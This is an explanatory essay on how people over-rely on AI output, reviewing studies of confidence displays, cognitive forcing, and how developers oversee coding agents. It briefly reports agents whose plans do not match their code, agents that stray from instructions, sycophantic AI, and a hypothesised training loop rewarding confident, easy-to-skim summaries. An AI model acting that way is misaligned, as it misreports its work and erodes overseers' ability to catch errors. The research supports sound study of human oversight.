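A display has to be calibrated on the questions its users ask. Suppose a shop's chatbot marks 1,000 answers "90% confident" and 900 of them are right. If 900 of the 1,000 are about products in general, and 95% of those (855) are right, then only 45 of the 100 answers about the shop's own refund rules are right. The label is accurate on average, but a clerk who handles refunds would see "90% confident" on answers that are right 45% of the time. The shop would need to test the label on a sample of refund questions with known answers, and again whenever the model or the rules changed.

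The display also has to show which part of the answer is uncertain. Programmers disliked a single score for a whole program because it didn't help them find the bug, and one said he felt little difference between 80% and 90%. Smaller marks don't always help either, and one programmer ignored the highlights on improbable tokens because there were so many. In a letter, the useful unit to mark is a claim that someone can check, such as "delivered on 3 March".

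Finally, the user needs to know what to do next. Even with the better highlights, programmers complained that they couldn't tell whether to delete something, add something or change the whole line. A mark on the delivery date could open the delivery record at the right entry, and a mark on an application deadline could give the agency's phone number.

Such a display could save a lot of work even if it were imperfect. Suppose 200 refund letters contain 1,000 checkable claims, 20 of them wrong, and the display marks 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. The clerk sees 114 marked claims, 16 of which are wrong. At 20 seconds each, checking them takes 38 minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours for all 1,000 claims.

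The other four errors have no mark, and a clerk who relies on the display may read past them. The programming study gave a hint of this. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the code pass every test the participants could run, but it failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted the faulty version. People in the other groups made the same mistake about as often, but those with the highlight took less time over it, 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 without highlights. With so few people, the difference in time may be due to chance. Planting unmarked wrong dates in the shop's letters would show whether clerks miss more of them with the display switched on.

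## Whether prompts, delays and counter-arguments make users think

Highlights and confidence scores help only people who stop to think about them. *Cognitive forcing* adds a step to an interface to make people think before they accept a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

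Suppose the shop's buyer asks a chatbot to summarize the kettle market and advise whether to stock more expensive models. Most chatbots would start writing at once. In an answer-first design, the buyer has to record an opinion before seeing the AI's summary, and can then revise it. In another design, the chatbot shows a message that it is working, and the buyer may form an opinion while waiting. An on-demand design shows the AI's advice only when the buyer clicks a button. The chatbot could ask a question instead of giving a verdict: "Sales of expensive kettles rose. Does that mean customers prefer them?" Or it could write the summary and attach a short critique, such as "These figures aren't adjusted for price rises."

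### Changing when people see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the answer-first, waiting and on-demand designs with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one by citing its estimated carbohydrate savings and similarity of flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different one.

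The analysis covers 199 people, who each tried two designs. In the table, "advice shown at once" includes a version that also showed the AI's confidence when it was low.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

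Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI's advice was wrong, people still did much better without the AI. Cognitive forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. These are rough estimates from rounded and statistically adjusted figures, so the real drop could be smaller or larger.

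According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings are less clear. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, which wasn't a significant difference, though they found the forcing designs more complex. They rated working without AI lowest (3.13). The claim about dislike rests mainly on a correlation between liking a design more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between effort and popularity, but people who think carefully may also be harder to please.

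The researchers also compared people by their *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of high scorers who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. The share who picked the right ingredient, whatever replacement they chose, rose by similar amounts: 21 percentage points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. Cognitive forcing therefore helped both groups avoid the AI's mistake, but high scorers were more likely to also find the best replacement.

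Extra thought may not help if people can't check the AI's answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Like predictions of reoffending, such judgements can't be checked when they are made.

It may be better to show users a full explanation when it makes the answer easy to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave users to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

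### Questions that help and questions that reassure

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues turned an AI's explanations into questions and asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. In an example from Business Digest, the statement is that violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing. The AI's question is whether one violent player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

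People who received questions recognized flawed statements better than people who received no feedback. They also did better than people who received ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right, even though those people only had to believe the AI to do well. According to an MIT Media Lab project page, the questions also made people more interested in checking other sources.

This is good evidence that questions can help people find flaws in an argument, but the flaws weren't mistakes the AI had made. Software can ask whether one violent player proves anything about the rest only if it has already identified where the argument fails. A chatbot that has misread a delivery date hasn't identified the error, so it has no basis for asking about it. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, recommends the technique to reduce overreliance but warns that such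 measures can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

Some questions make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the clarifying questions that chatbots increasingly ask before they answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The chatbot's replies respected these preferences, but two of the three replies each person received broke a requirement, such as by giving a delivery time of two weeks.

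| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people accept more replies, both correct and mistaken, without making them better at telling the two apart. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of replies with a mistake related to one of those questions, compared with 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the chatbot has understood them. The questions also made people more satisfied.

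Suspicion alone did little to stop people from accepting mistakes. At the end of the study, the researchers pointed out each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the mistake, 90% of those where they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% of those where they had noticed nothing. They answered from memory and may have overstated how much they noticed, but the results suggest that a prompt has to help users find the mistake rather than just make them uneasy.

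### Critiques of the AI's suggestions

*It makes you think* tested *provocations*, one- or two-sentence critiques attached to an AI's suggestions. Twenty-four people chose either charities to receive grants or films for a family evening. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants saw a provocation beside each criterion. For example, one criterion favoured charities with a record of good work, and its provocation led a participant to realize that a new charity might not have had time to build one.

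Such remarks show that provocations made some people think, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how varied their choices were, how often they reflected aloud, how many changes they made, or how they scored overall on questionnaires about reflection and trust. With 12 people in each group, the study could have detected only large effects.

People who saw provocations even agreed less that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for those who did not see them (*p* = .039). The researchers asked many questions, so this difference may be due to chance. It could also be real, because a reader who sees the AI criticize its own suggestion may assume that it has already found the problems.

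In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, participants received an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

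The group shown the prompt about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the what-if group, which accepted the most. Neither prompt was significantly better than the "Proceed" button, although according to the abstract the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance". Participants nevertheless rated the what-if prompt as more helpful than the assumptions prompt.

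An adjusted analysis in the same paper gives the assumptions group significantly lower odds of an accurate judgement than the "Proceed" group. It also reverses the order of all four groups and the difference between tasks with and without mistakes. The most likely explanation is that the analysis has accurate and inaccurate judgements the wrong way round. If so, it supports the assumptions prompt, but Ghosh and colleagues would need to confirm the mix-up.

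### One market summary under three designs

Suppose the chatbot gives the shop's buyer this summary: "UK shops sold 1.2 million kettles priced above £60 last year, up from 1 million. Customers are moving upmarket, so double your range of expensive kettles."

The summary has three problems. The shop's own sales of expensive kettles fell by a third last year. Many kettles that used to cost £55 now cost £62, so sales above £60 could rise even if customers bought the same models. The sales figures in the source are for the whole of Europe.

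| Problem | Answer first | Question about the reasoning | Short critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own sales fell | Exposed if the buyer remembers them | Probably missed | Exposed only if the AI has the shop's records |
| Prices rose | Exposed only if the buyer thinks of it | Exposed by "Could anything else explain the rise?" | Exposed by "These figures don't allow for price rises" |
| The figures are for Europe | Missed | Missed | Exposed only if the AI rereads the source |

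The answer-first design depends on what the buyer already knows. A buyer who remembers the poor sales and writes "no" will be surprised by the chatbot's advice to double the range and have reason to investigate it, but one who has forgotten them and writes "yes" will feel confirmed. Questions and critiques can expose the gap in the reasoning only if they are specific. A critique such as "past growth may not continue" applies to almost any market summary and wouldn't lead the buyer to think of prices.

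The buyer is likely to miss the mislabelled figures with any of the three designs, because the sentence looks just as plausible with "UK" as with "Europe". Zheng and colleagues tested 21 people before their main study and found that six noticed that a reply broke a stated requirement, but only one noticed that a reply contradicted its source. A prompt to open the source might help the buyer more than a prompt to think harder, especially if it linked straight to the table of sales.

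### What happens over weeks of use

People who worry about lasting effects often cite *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

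The survey recorded how much critical thinking people said they did, but didn't test how well they could do it or whether that had changed. Fortune (2025) nevertheless described the finding as a link between leaning on AI and "weaker critical thinking". Someone who gives commas little thought because they trust an AI to correct them hasn't necessarily lost any ability. Confidence in the AI may also result from thinking less critically about it.

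*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked 67 people for a month. They judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed their judgements with an AI, then judged new items alone. Their accuracy was 21% higher on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy had fallen by 15.3%. Answering before each discussion didn't prevent this decline. Boredom may have contributed to it, and the study was small.

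Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place in a single session, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). It cites a study by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved depended on how they chose to use the AI's feedback. This gives some hope that a design could teach better habits, but players who choose to study their mistakes may differ from those an interface forces to study them.

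Longer randomized trials are possible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 Americans and randomly assigned them to a flattering AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Outcomes included social satisfaction and whether people preferred advice from AI or from other people. In a similar trial, researchers could plant mistakes in the answers and test whether people who used a challenging AI were still catching them in the third week.

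The effect of a fixed prompt will probably fade. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling through short videos, warns that people may respond to an unchanging interruption at first and gradually ignore it. In the study of provocations, one participant was already "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and the study's 90 minutes were hardly long enough for participants to tire of a new feature.

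People can also avoid the extra step. Participants in the meal and writing experiments couldn't switch it off, but the shop's buyer could ask another chatbot the same question. Riva, a researcher, told the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that people in health care or law may put up with such demands because the stakes are high, while consumers usually abandon products that make them think harder.

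### Saving the extra step for doubtful answers

One way to address these objections is to interrupt people only when an answer is doubtful or a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone asking for a synonym, for example, doesn't need to write down their own view first. Participants in the study of provocations similarly said they would pay more attention to critiques when awarding grants than when choosing films, and less when they were in a hurry.

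The meal experiment gives a rough idea of what targeting could achieve. Cognitive forcing improved accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have reduced it by about 5 points when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the answer has at least a 21% chance of being wrong. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the minimum chance of error that made cognitive forcing worthwhile would fall to less than 3%.

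The second chatbot in the calibration example made 19 of its 20 mistakes in the half of its answers marked "62%". With an extra step on every answer, users would make slightly fewer right decisions than with no extra steps. With an extra step on only the doubtful half, they would make about two more, with half the interruptions. These estimates assume that people would react as they did in the meal experiment. But they might pay more attention to a prompt they saw less often, and they might become less careful with answers that came without one.

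The closest experiments don't show whether it helps to target the answers most likely to be wrong. In the meal study, one version displayed the AI's confidence only when it was unsure, but people did no better with it than with the plain explanation. Like Bansal and colleagues' adaptive highlights, this version changed what people saw but didn't require them to do anything. Kim and colleagues' hedges did lead people to search, but the hedged answers were chosen at random. A direct test would require the same step on every answer, on a random half, or on the half most likely to be wrong, and compare the results.

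Targeting interruptions by stakes is also difficult because the chatbot often has no information about the stakes. The buyer might ask the same question about kettles out of curiosity or to prepare for a £50,000 order. The ordering software records the amount, so the shop could let the buyer read the summary without interruption and require a reason, with a link to the sales figures, before an order of that size goes through.

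## Whether users can review work done by agents

The shop can require a reason before a £50,000 order because the order is a single decision. An *agent*, an AI system that carries out many steps with little direction between them, may make hundreds of small decisions before its user sees anything. Suppose a manager at the shop asks a coding agent for a program that decides refunds. The agent reads the shop's existing software, changes a dozen files, runs some tests and corrects what fails. The manager then receives a working program, a long log of the agent's steps and a message that the program is ready and all tests pass.

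Programming is the best-studied example of this kind of review, partly because researchers can run the finished code to check whether it is right. Software companies also keep records of who approved each change.

### Checks that couldn't have revealed the defect

Nearly thirty years after defending delegation against Shneiderman, Maes co-wrote *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people check the work they delegate. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task mattered little, and once the AI had done well a few times. Some described long exchanges in which they typed "yes" or "fix this" without thinking about the content. According to the abstract, people recognized such lapses only afterwards, but the interviews were more mixed. One person knew they weren't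 checking and blamed a lack of discipline, while another noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before they handed it in. Code with a visible failure didn't pass, and a comment explained the problem. Code with a silent defect passed, although it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

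Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it.

One task shows how a reasonable check can miss an error. The program had to work out what a member owed from approved, refunded and cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing cancelled charges wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A test with a £20 charge and a £20 refund would, because the balance should be zero.

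Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 without a targeted check |

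Most participants who missed a defect had done more than the required checks. In 28 of the 43 failures, participants ran extra checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another six, they relied on the required checks alone. In the remaining nine, they produced evidence that showed the defect, but they misread it in five cases and recognized the defect but failed to fix it in four.

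Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49). A company deciding which approvals to doubt would learn more by asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked than by asking how confident they were.

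The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen the results for their first three solutions. Reviewers at work seldom get feedback this quickly. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking after the feedback, but they recognized more of the defects. Some of the improvement may have come from practice and some from suspicion, since one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions".

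A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. People who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that round caught about 39% of silent defects. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level, so chance probably accounts for some of the drop.

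The overall detection rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. Real projects have higher stakes but far more code to read.

### Four shortcuts developers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 developers supervised agents at work in the summer of 2025. Much of their effort came before the agent started, when they set limits on what it could touch, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. When it finished, they had to review code that they found harder to read because they hadn't written it. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review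 everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts.

To cope, the developers used four shortcuts. One was to read the agent's plan instead of its code. But the plan may not match the code, just as a reasoning trace may not match the computation behind an answer. The plan for the refund program might state that the 30 days run from delivery, while the code counts from the date of the order. A manager who read only the plan would approve the correct rule without noticing that the program applies a different one. The developers had reason to be wary, since one had seen agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes "go on a tangent."

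The developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. *Looks Fine to Me* comes close to testing this assumption directly, since every silent defect passed the automatic checks. One developer was willing to ignore the code if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. That could work where the tests cover every requirement. But an agent that writes both the code and the tests can misread the refund rule the same way in both.

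The third shortcut was skimming. Developers glanced over the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of the changes, or asked the agent to draw a diagram. Skimming can catch an unnecessary file or a misplaced function, but it is much less likely to catch a line that counts from the wrong date. A diagram drawn by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake.

Finally, developers trusted the agent when they were working on something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. As with repeated answers from one chatbot, agreement means little if both agents make the same mistake. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work seems the most worrying of the four shortcuts because that is where people are least able to notice an error.

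Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair given how much code the developers had to review. But the interviews don't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for one company, and most of the jobs they gave agents were small. One developer took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on his or her exact knowledge of the code to make decisions.

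Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects, then compared their findings with discussions on Reddit. They too found that developers concentrated their effort on planning. Developers also handed some supervision to other agents and saved instructions they would otherwise have had to repeat.

### Twice the output and less review

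Reviewers are more tempted to take shortcuts when they have more work to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of *pull requests*. These are proposed changes that colleagues can examine before they are added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

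| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI wasn't responsible for all of the growth in output. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI raised output by about 46%. Even this estimate is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

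The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. At the rates in the table, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while the number nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if reviewers don't have time for careful review, although some may have read a change closely and found nothing wrong.

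It is less clear whether the code got worse. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say these measures miss many defects and any long-term damage to the code. A company can reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so some defects may not appear in the figures for months. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the mistakes that people would have caught, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

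The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so its experience may not be typical. But similar patterns appear in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew.

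### The irony of automation

More reviewers would reduce the load, but they would still need the skill to recognize a mistake. In 1983, Bainbridge described an *irony of automation*: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Routine work keeps people in practice and aware of what is going on. Automation takes over that work and leaves them the rare, difficult cases. A clerk who worked out refunds by hand every day would know the exceptions to the rules. After a year of approving a program's decisions, the same clerk might have forgotten those exceptions when an unusual complaint arrived.

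Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through *approval fatigue*. Many agents repeatedly ask for permission, for instance to run a command or change a file, and people stop reading the requests because they are usually harmless. If an agent made 60 requests a day and one in 600 was harmful, a user would have to read ten days of requests, on average, to stop one harmful action.

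The rest of the argument comes from Bainbridge, who held that people who delegate their work for long periods become worse at judging the result. Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could reinforce itself. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains or adjusts its agents, a tired reviewer's quick approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even less careful.

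Much of this is inference, since the paper is a position paper with no new measurements. It draws on experiments in which people accepted wrong advice, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues (Passi co-wrote both papers). These sources support the claim that people often review AI output poorly. To show that reviewing agents' work makes people worse at reviewing, researchers would have to test the same reviewers on planted defects over several months and compare them with people who still did the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence on agents as only emerging and present the training loop as a possibility.

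Some experiments address skill more directly. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, all of which a reviewer needs to do. This shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but not that experts lose one they already have. People's unaided accuracy did fall in the month-long study of news items, but they were judging news, not supervising an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* found no link between use of agents and detection, but this is weak evidence against the argument because the study had only 36 participants and compared people who had chosen their own habits.

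Contrary to the slogan, the loss of skill also seems to come mostly from not doing the work rather than from overseeing it. A developer who reviews an agent's code in the morning and writes code in the afternoon might lose very little skill. The cause matters for the remedy, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI as one measure.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorize, often while keeping track of a plan with many steps. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The difference between documents and actions doesn't rule out adaptation, since the developers who split large jobs into small ones had already changed how they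 worked.

A second objection is that better explanations, logs and displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that tired people use good displays badly and that no display can change a manager's demand for more output. Data from He and colleagues fit this reply, since the company based its target on the number of pull requests and not on the quality of review.

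The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems get better at doing what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that much of AI training relies on people's ratings. If people give higher ratings to fluent and agreeable output, training on those ratings won't make up for careless review. The objection is stronger for routine work with good automatic tests, where a company could reasonably no longer read every change if it measured how many mistakes got through.

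### Designs for reviewing finished work

Several designs aim to give reviewers something better than a long log. There is little evidence yet on whether these designs help people catch more mistakes.

| Design | Evidence from users |
|---|---|
| A plan that the user and agent edit together | Developers describe using such plans, but the interviews don't measure the effect on errors |
| Related changes grouped and shown as differences | Small studies with 12 and 16 developers |
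| Tests tied to stated requirements | A proposal that follows from how people missed silent defects |
| Check-ins at milestones | Surveys of what developers prefer |
| Planted errors that measure attention | Researchers use them in experiments, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test them as a workplace routine |

With a jointly edited plan, the manager could correct "count from the order date" before the agent built a program on it. This takes much less work than finding the mistake later, which developers gave as a reason for planning carefully. They sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show the agent what they meant. But someone still has to check that the finished code follows the plan.

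Programmers already review changes with a *diff*, a display that marks what someone has added, removed or altered. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes in it, so that people can judge related actions together instead of approving them one by one. Large diffs are hard to read, so some researchers draw them as maps. In *Rasoi*, Sahni (2026) gave 12 developers a map of how each of the agent's edits changed the structure of their own software. Over a week, the map helped them see whether changes stayed within the task and notice unexpected restructuring. It would be less useful for the billing defect, because the structure could look the same whether the code ignored refunds or subtracted them.

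*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tested a similar idea in a randomized comparison. Eight developers worked with an agent through a chat window and a graph of the project, and eight had only the chat. The researchers compared the groups' understanding of the project, performance, mental effort and trust in the agent. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

Tests tied to requirements address the step where most participants in *Looks Fine to Me* went wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a system could explain what a passing check establishes and point out the requirements that no check covers. For the refund program, the display might look like this:

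| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund items returned within 30 days of delivery | Return on day 26 | Passed |
| Refuse later returns | Return on day 31 | Passed |
| Send refunds over £100 to a manager | None | – |
| Subtract earlier partial refunds | None | – |

"All tests pass" would still be true, but the manager could see that the tests covered only half the rules. The list would have to come from the shop's own rules, because an agent that had overlooked a rule could leave it off the list too. The manager would also need to check what each test does. For example, the test on day 26 can show whether the program counts from delivery or from the order only if the two dates are far enough apart to change the decision.

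Check-ins at milestones are a compromise between constant requests for approval and a single approval at the end. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 developers who used coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13 developers, was that subtle bugs would get through review. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints over confirming everything at the end. These figures show what people prefer, which earlier experiments found can be a poor guide to what helps them catch errors.

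Hedwig is a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask for approval. Shukla and colleagues tested it on 11 operations, using invented records of a cautious and a permissive developer rather than real developers. Another language model decided which operations needed a check-in. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four operations that needed one and two that didn't. Anthropic's Claude Code, given the developer's preferences as written rules, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who needed no check-ins, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code didn't ask at all.

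Hedwig also asks less often about changes that resemble ones the developer has approved. That saves time if the developer read those changes. But someone with approval fatigue approves nearly everything, so Hedwig would learn to ask that person less often. Developers can set fixed limits that Hedwig must follow, which would protect the most important files. A safer version might reduce its check-ins only after the developer has shown that they still catch mistakes.

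An employer can test reviewers by planting errors, as researchers did in the experiments, provided that it removes any the reviewer misses before the work goes into use. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses errors could be given a break, a different task or more training. They warn that any such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI. This would show whether anyone understood the work, though someone who understands a program can still overlook a wrong date in it.

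An employer would need to plant a lot of errors to measure how well one reviewer catches them. If a reviewer caught 8 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones agents really make. The same reviewers might appear to catch three-quarters of mistakes if the planted errors were like the billing defect, but fewer than one in ten if they were like the hardest error in *Looks Fine to Me*.

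## Whether the user is the right one to check

A reviewer has to catch mistakes and replace them with something better, and a suspicious reviewer will sometimes reject work that was fine. This gives people who favour delegation a powerful argument that, once an AI is more accurate than its user, the user's corrections make the results worse, so it is better to accept every answer.

### The break-even point

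Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *d* the share of wrong answers the user catches, and *f* the share of right answers the user wrongly rejects. After rejecting an answer, the user supplies another, which is right with probability *h*.

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of *p*. Checking repairs an answer if the AI is wrong, the user notices and the replacement is right, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)·*d*·*h*. It spoils an answer if the AI is right, the user rejects it and the replacement is wrong, with probability *p*·*f*·(1 − *h*). Checking therefore changes accuracy by

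(1 − *p*)·*d*·*h* − *p*·*f*·(1 − *h*)

Suppose a user rejects half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and replaces each with an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the user fixes 6 answers in every 100 and spoils 3.2, so accuracy rises by 2.8 percentage points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the user fixes 1.5 and spoils 3.8, so accuracy falls by 2.3 points.

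The gain and the loss are equal when *p*/(1 − *p*) = (*d*/*f*) × (*h*/(1 − *h*)). In the example, this is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 right answers for every wrong one, or an AI accuracy of 88%. Above that level, this user should stop correcting the AI. The threshold is higher than the user's own accuracy, so someone who gets only 60% of the replacements right can still improve an AI that is right 80% of the time.

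The table shows the break-even accuracy for four reviewers. The second row uses catch rates from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. The last two rows use the study of exam problems. The values of *h* are assumptions.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Break-even if *h* = 0.5 | If *h* = 0.8 | If *h* = 0.95 |
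|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50% | 10% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| Experts on teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 81% | 95% | 99% |
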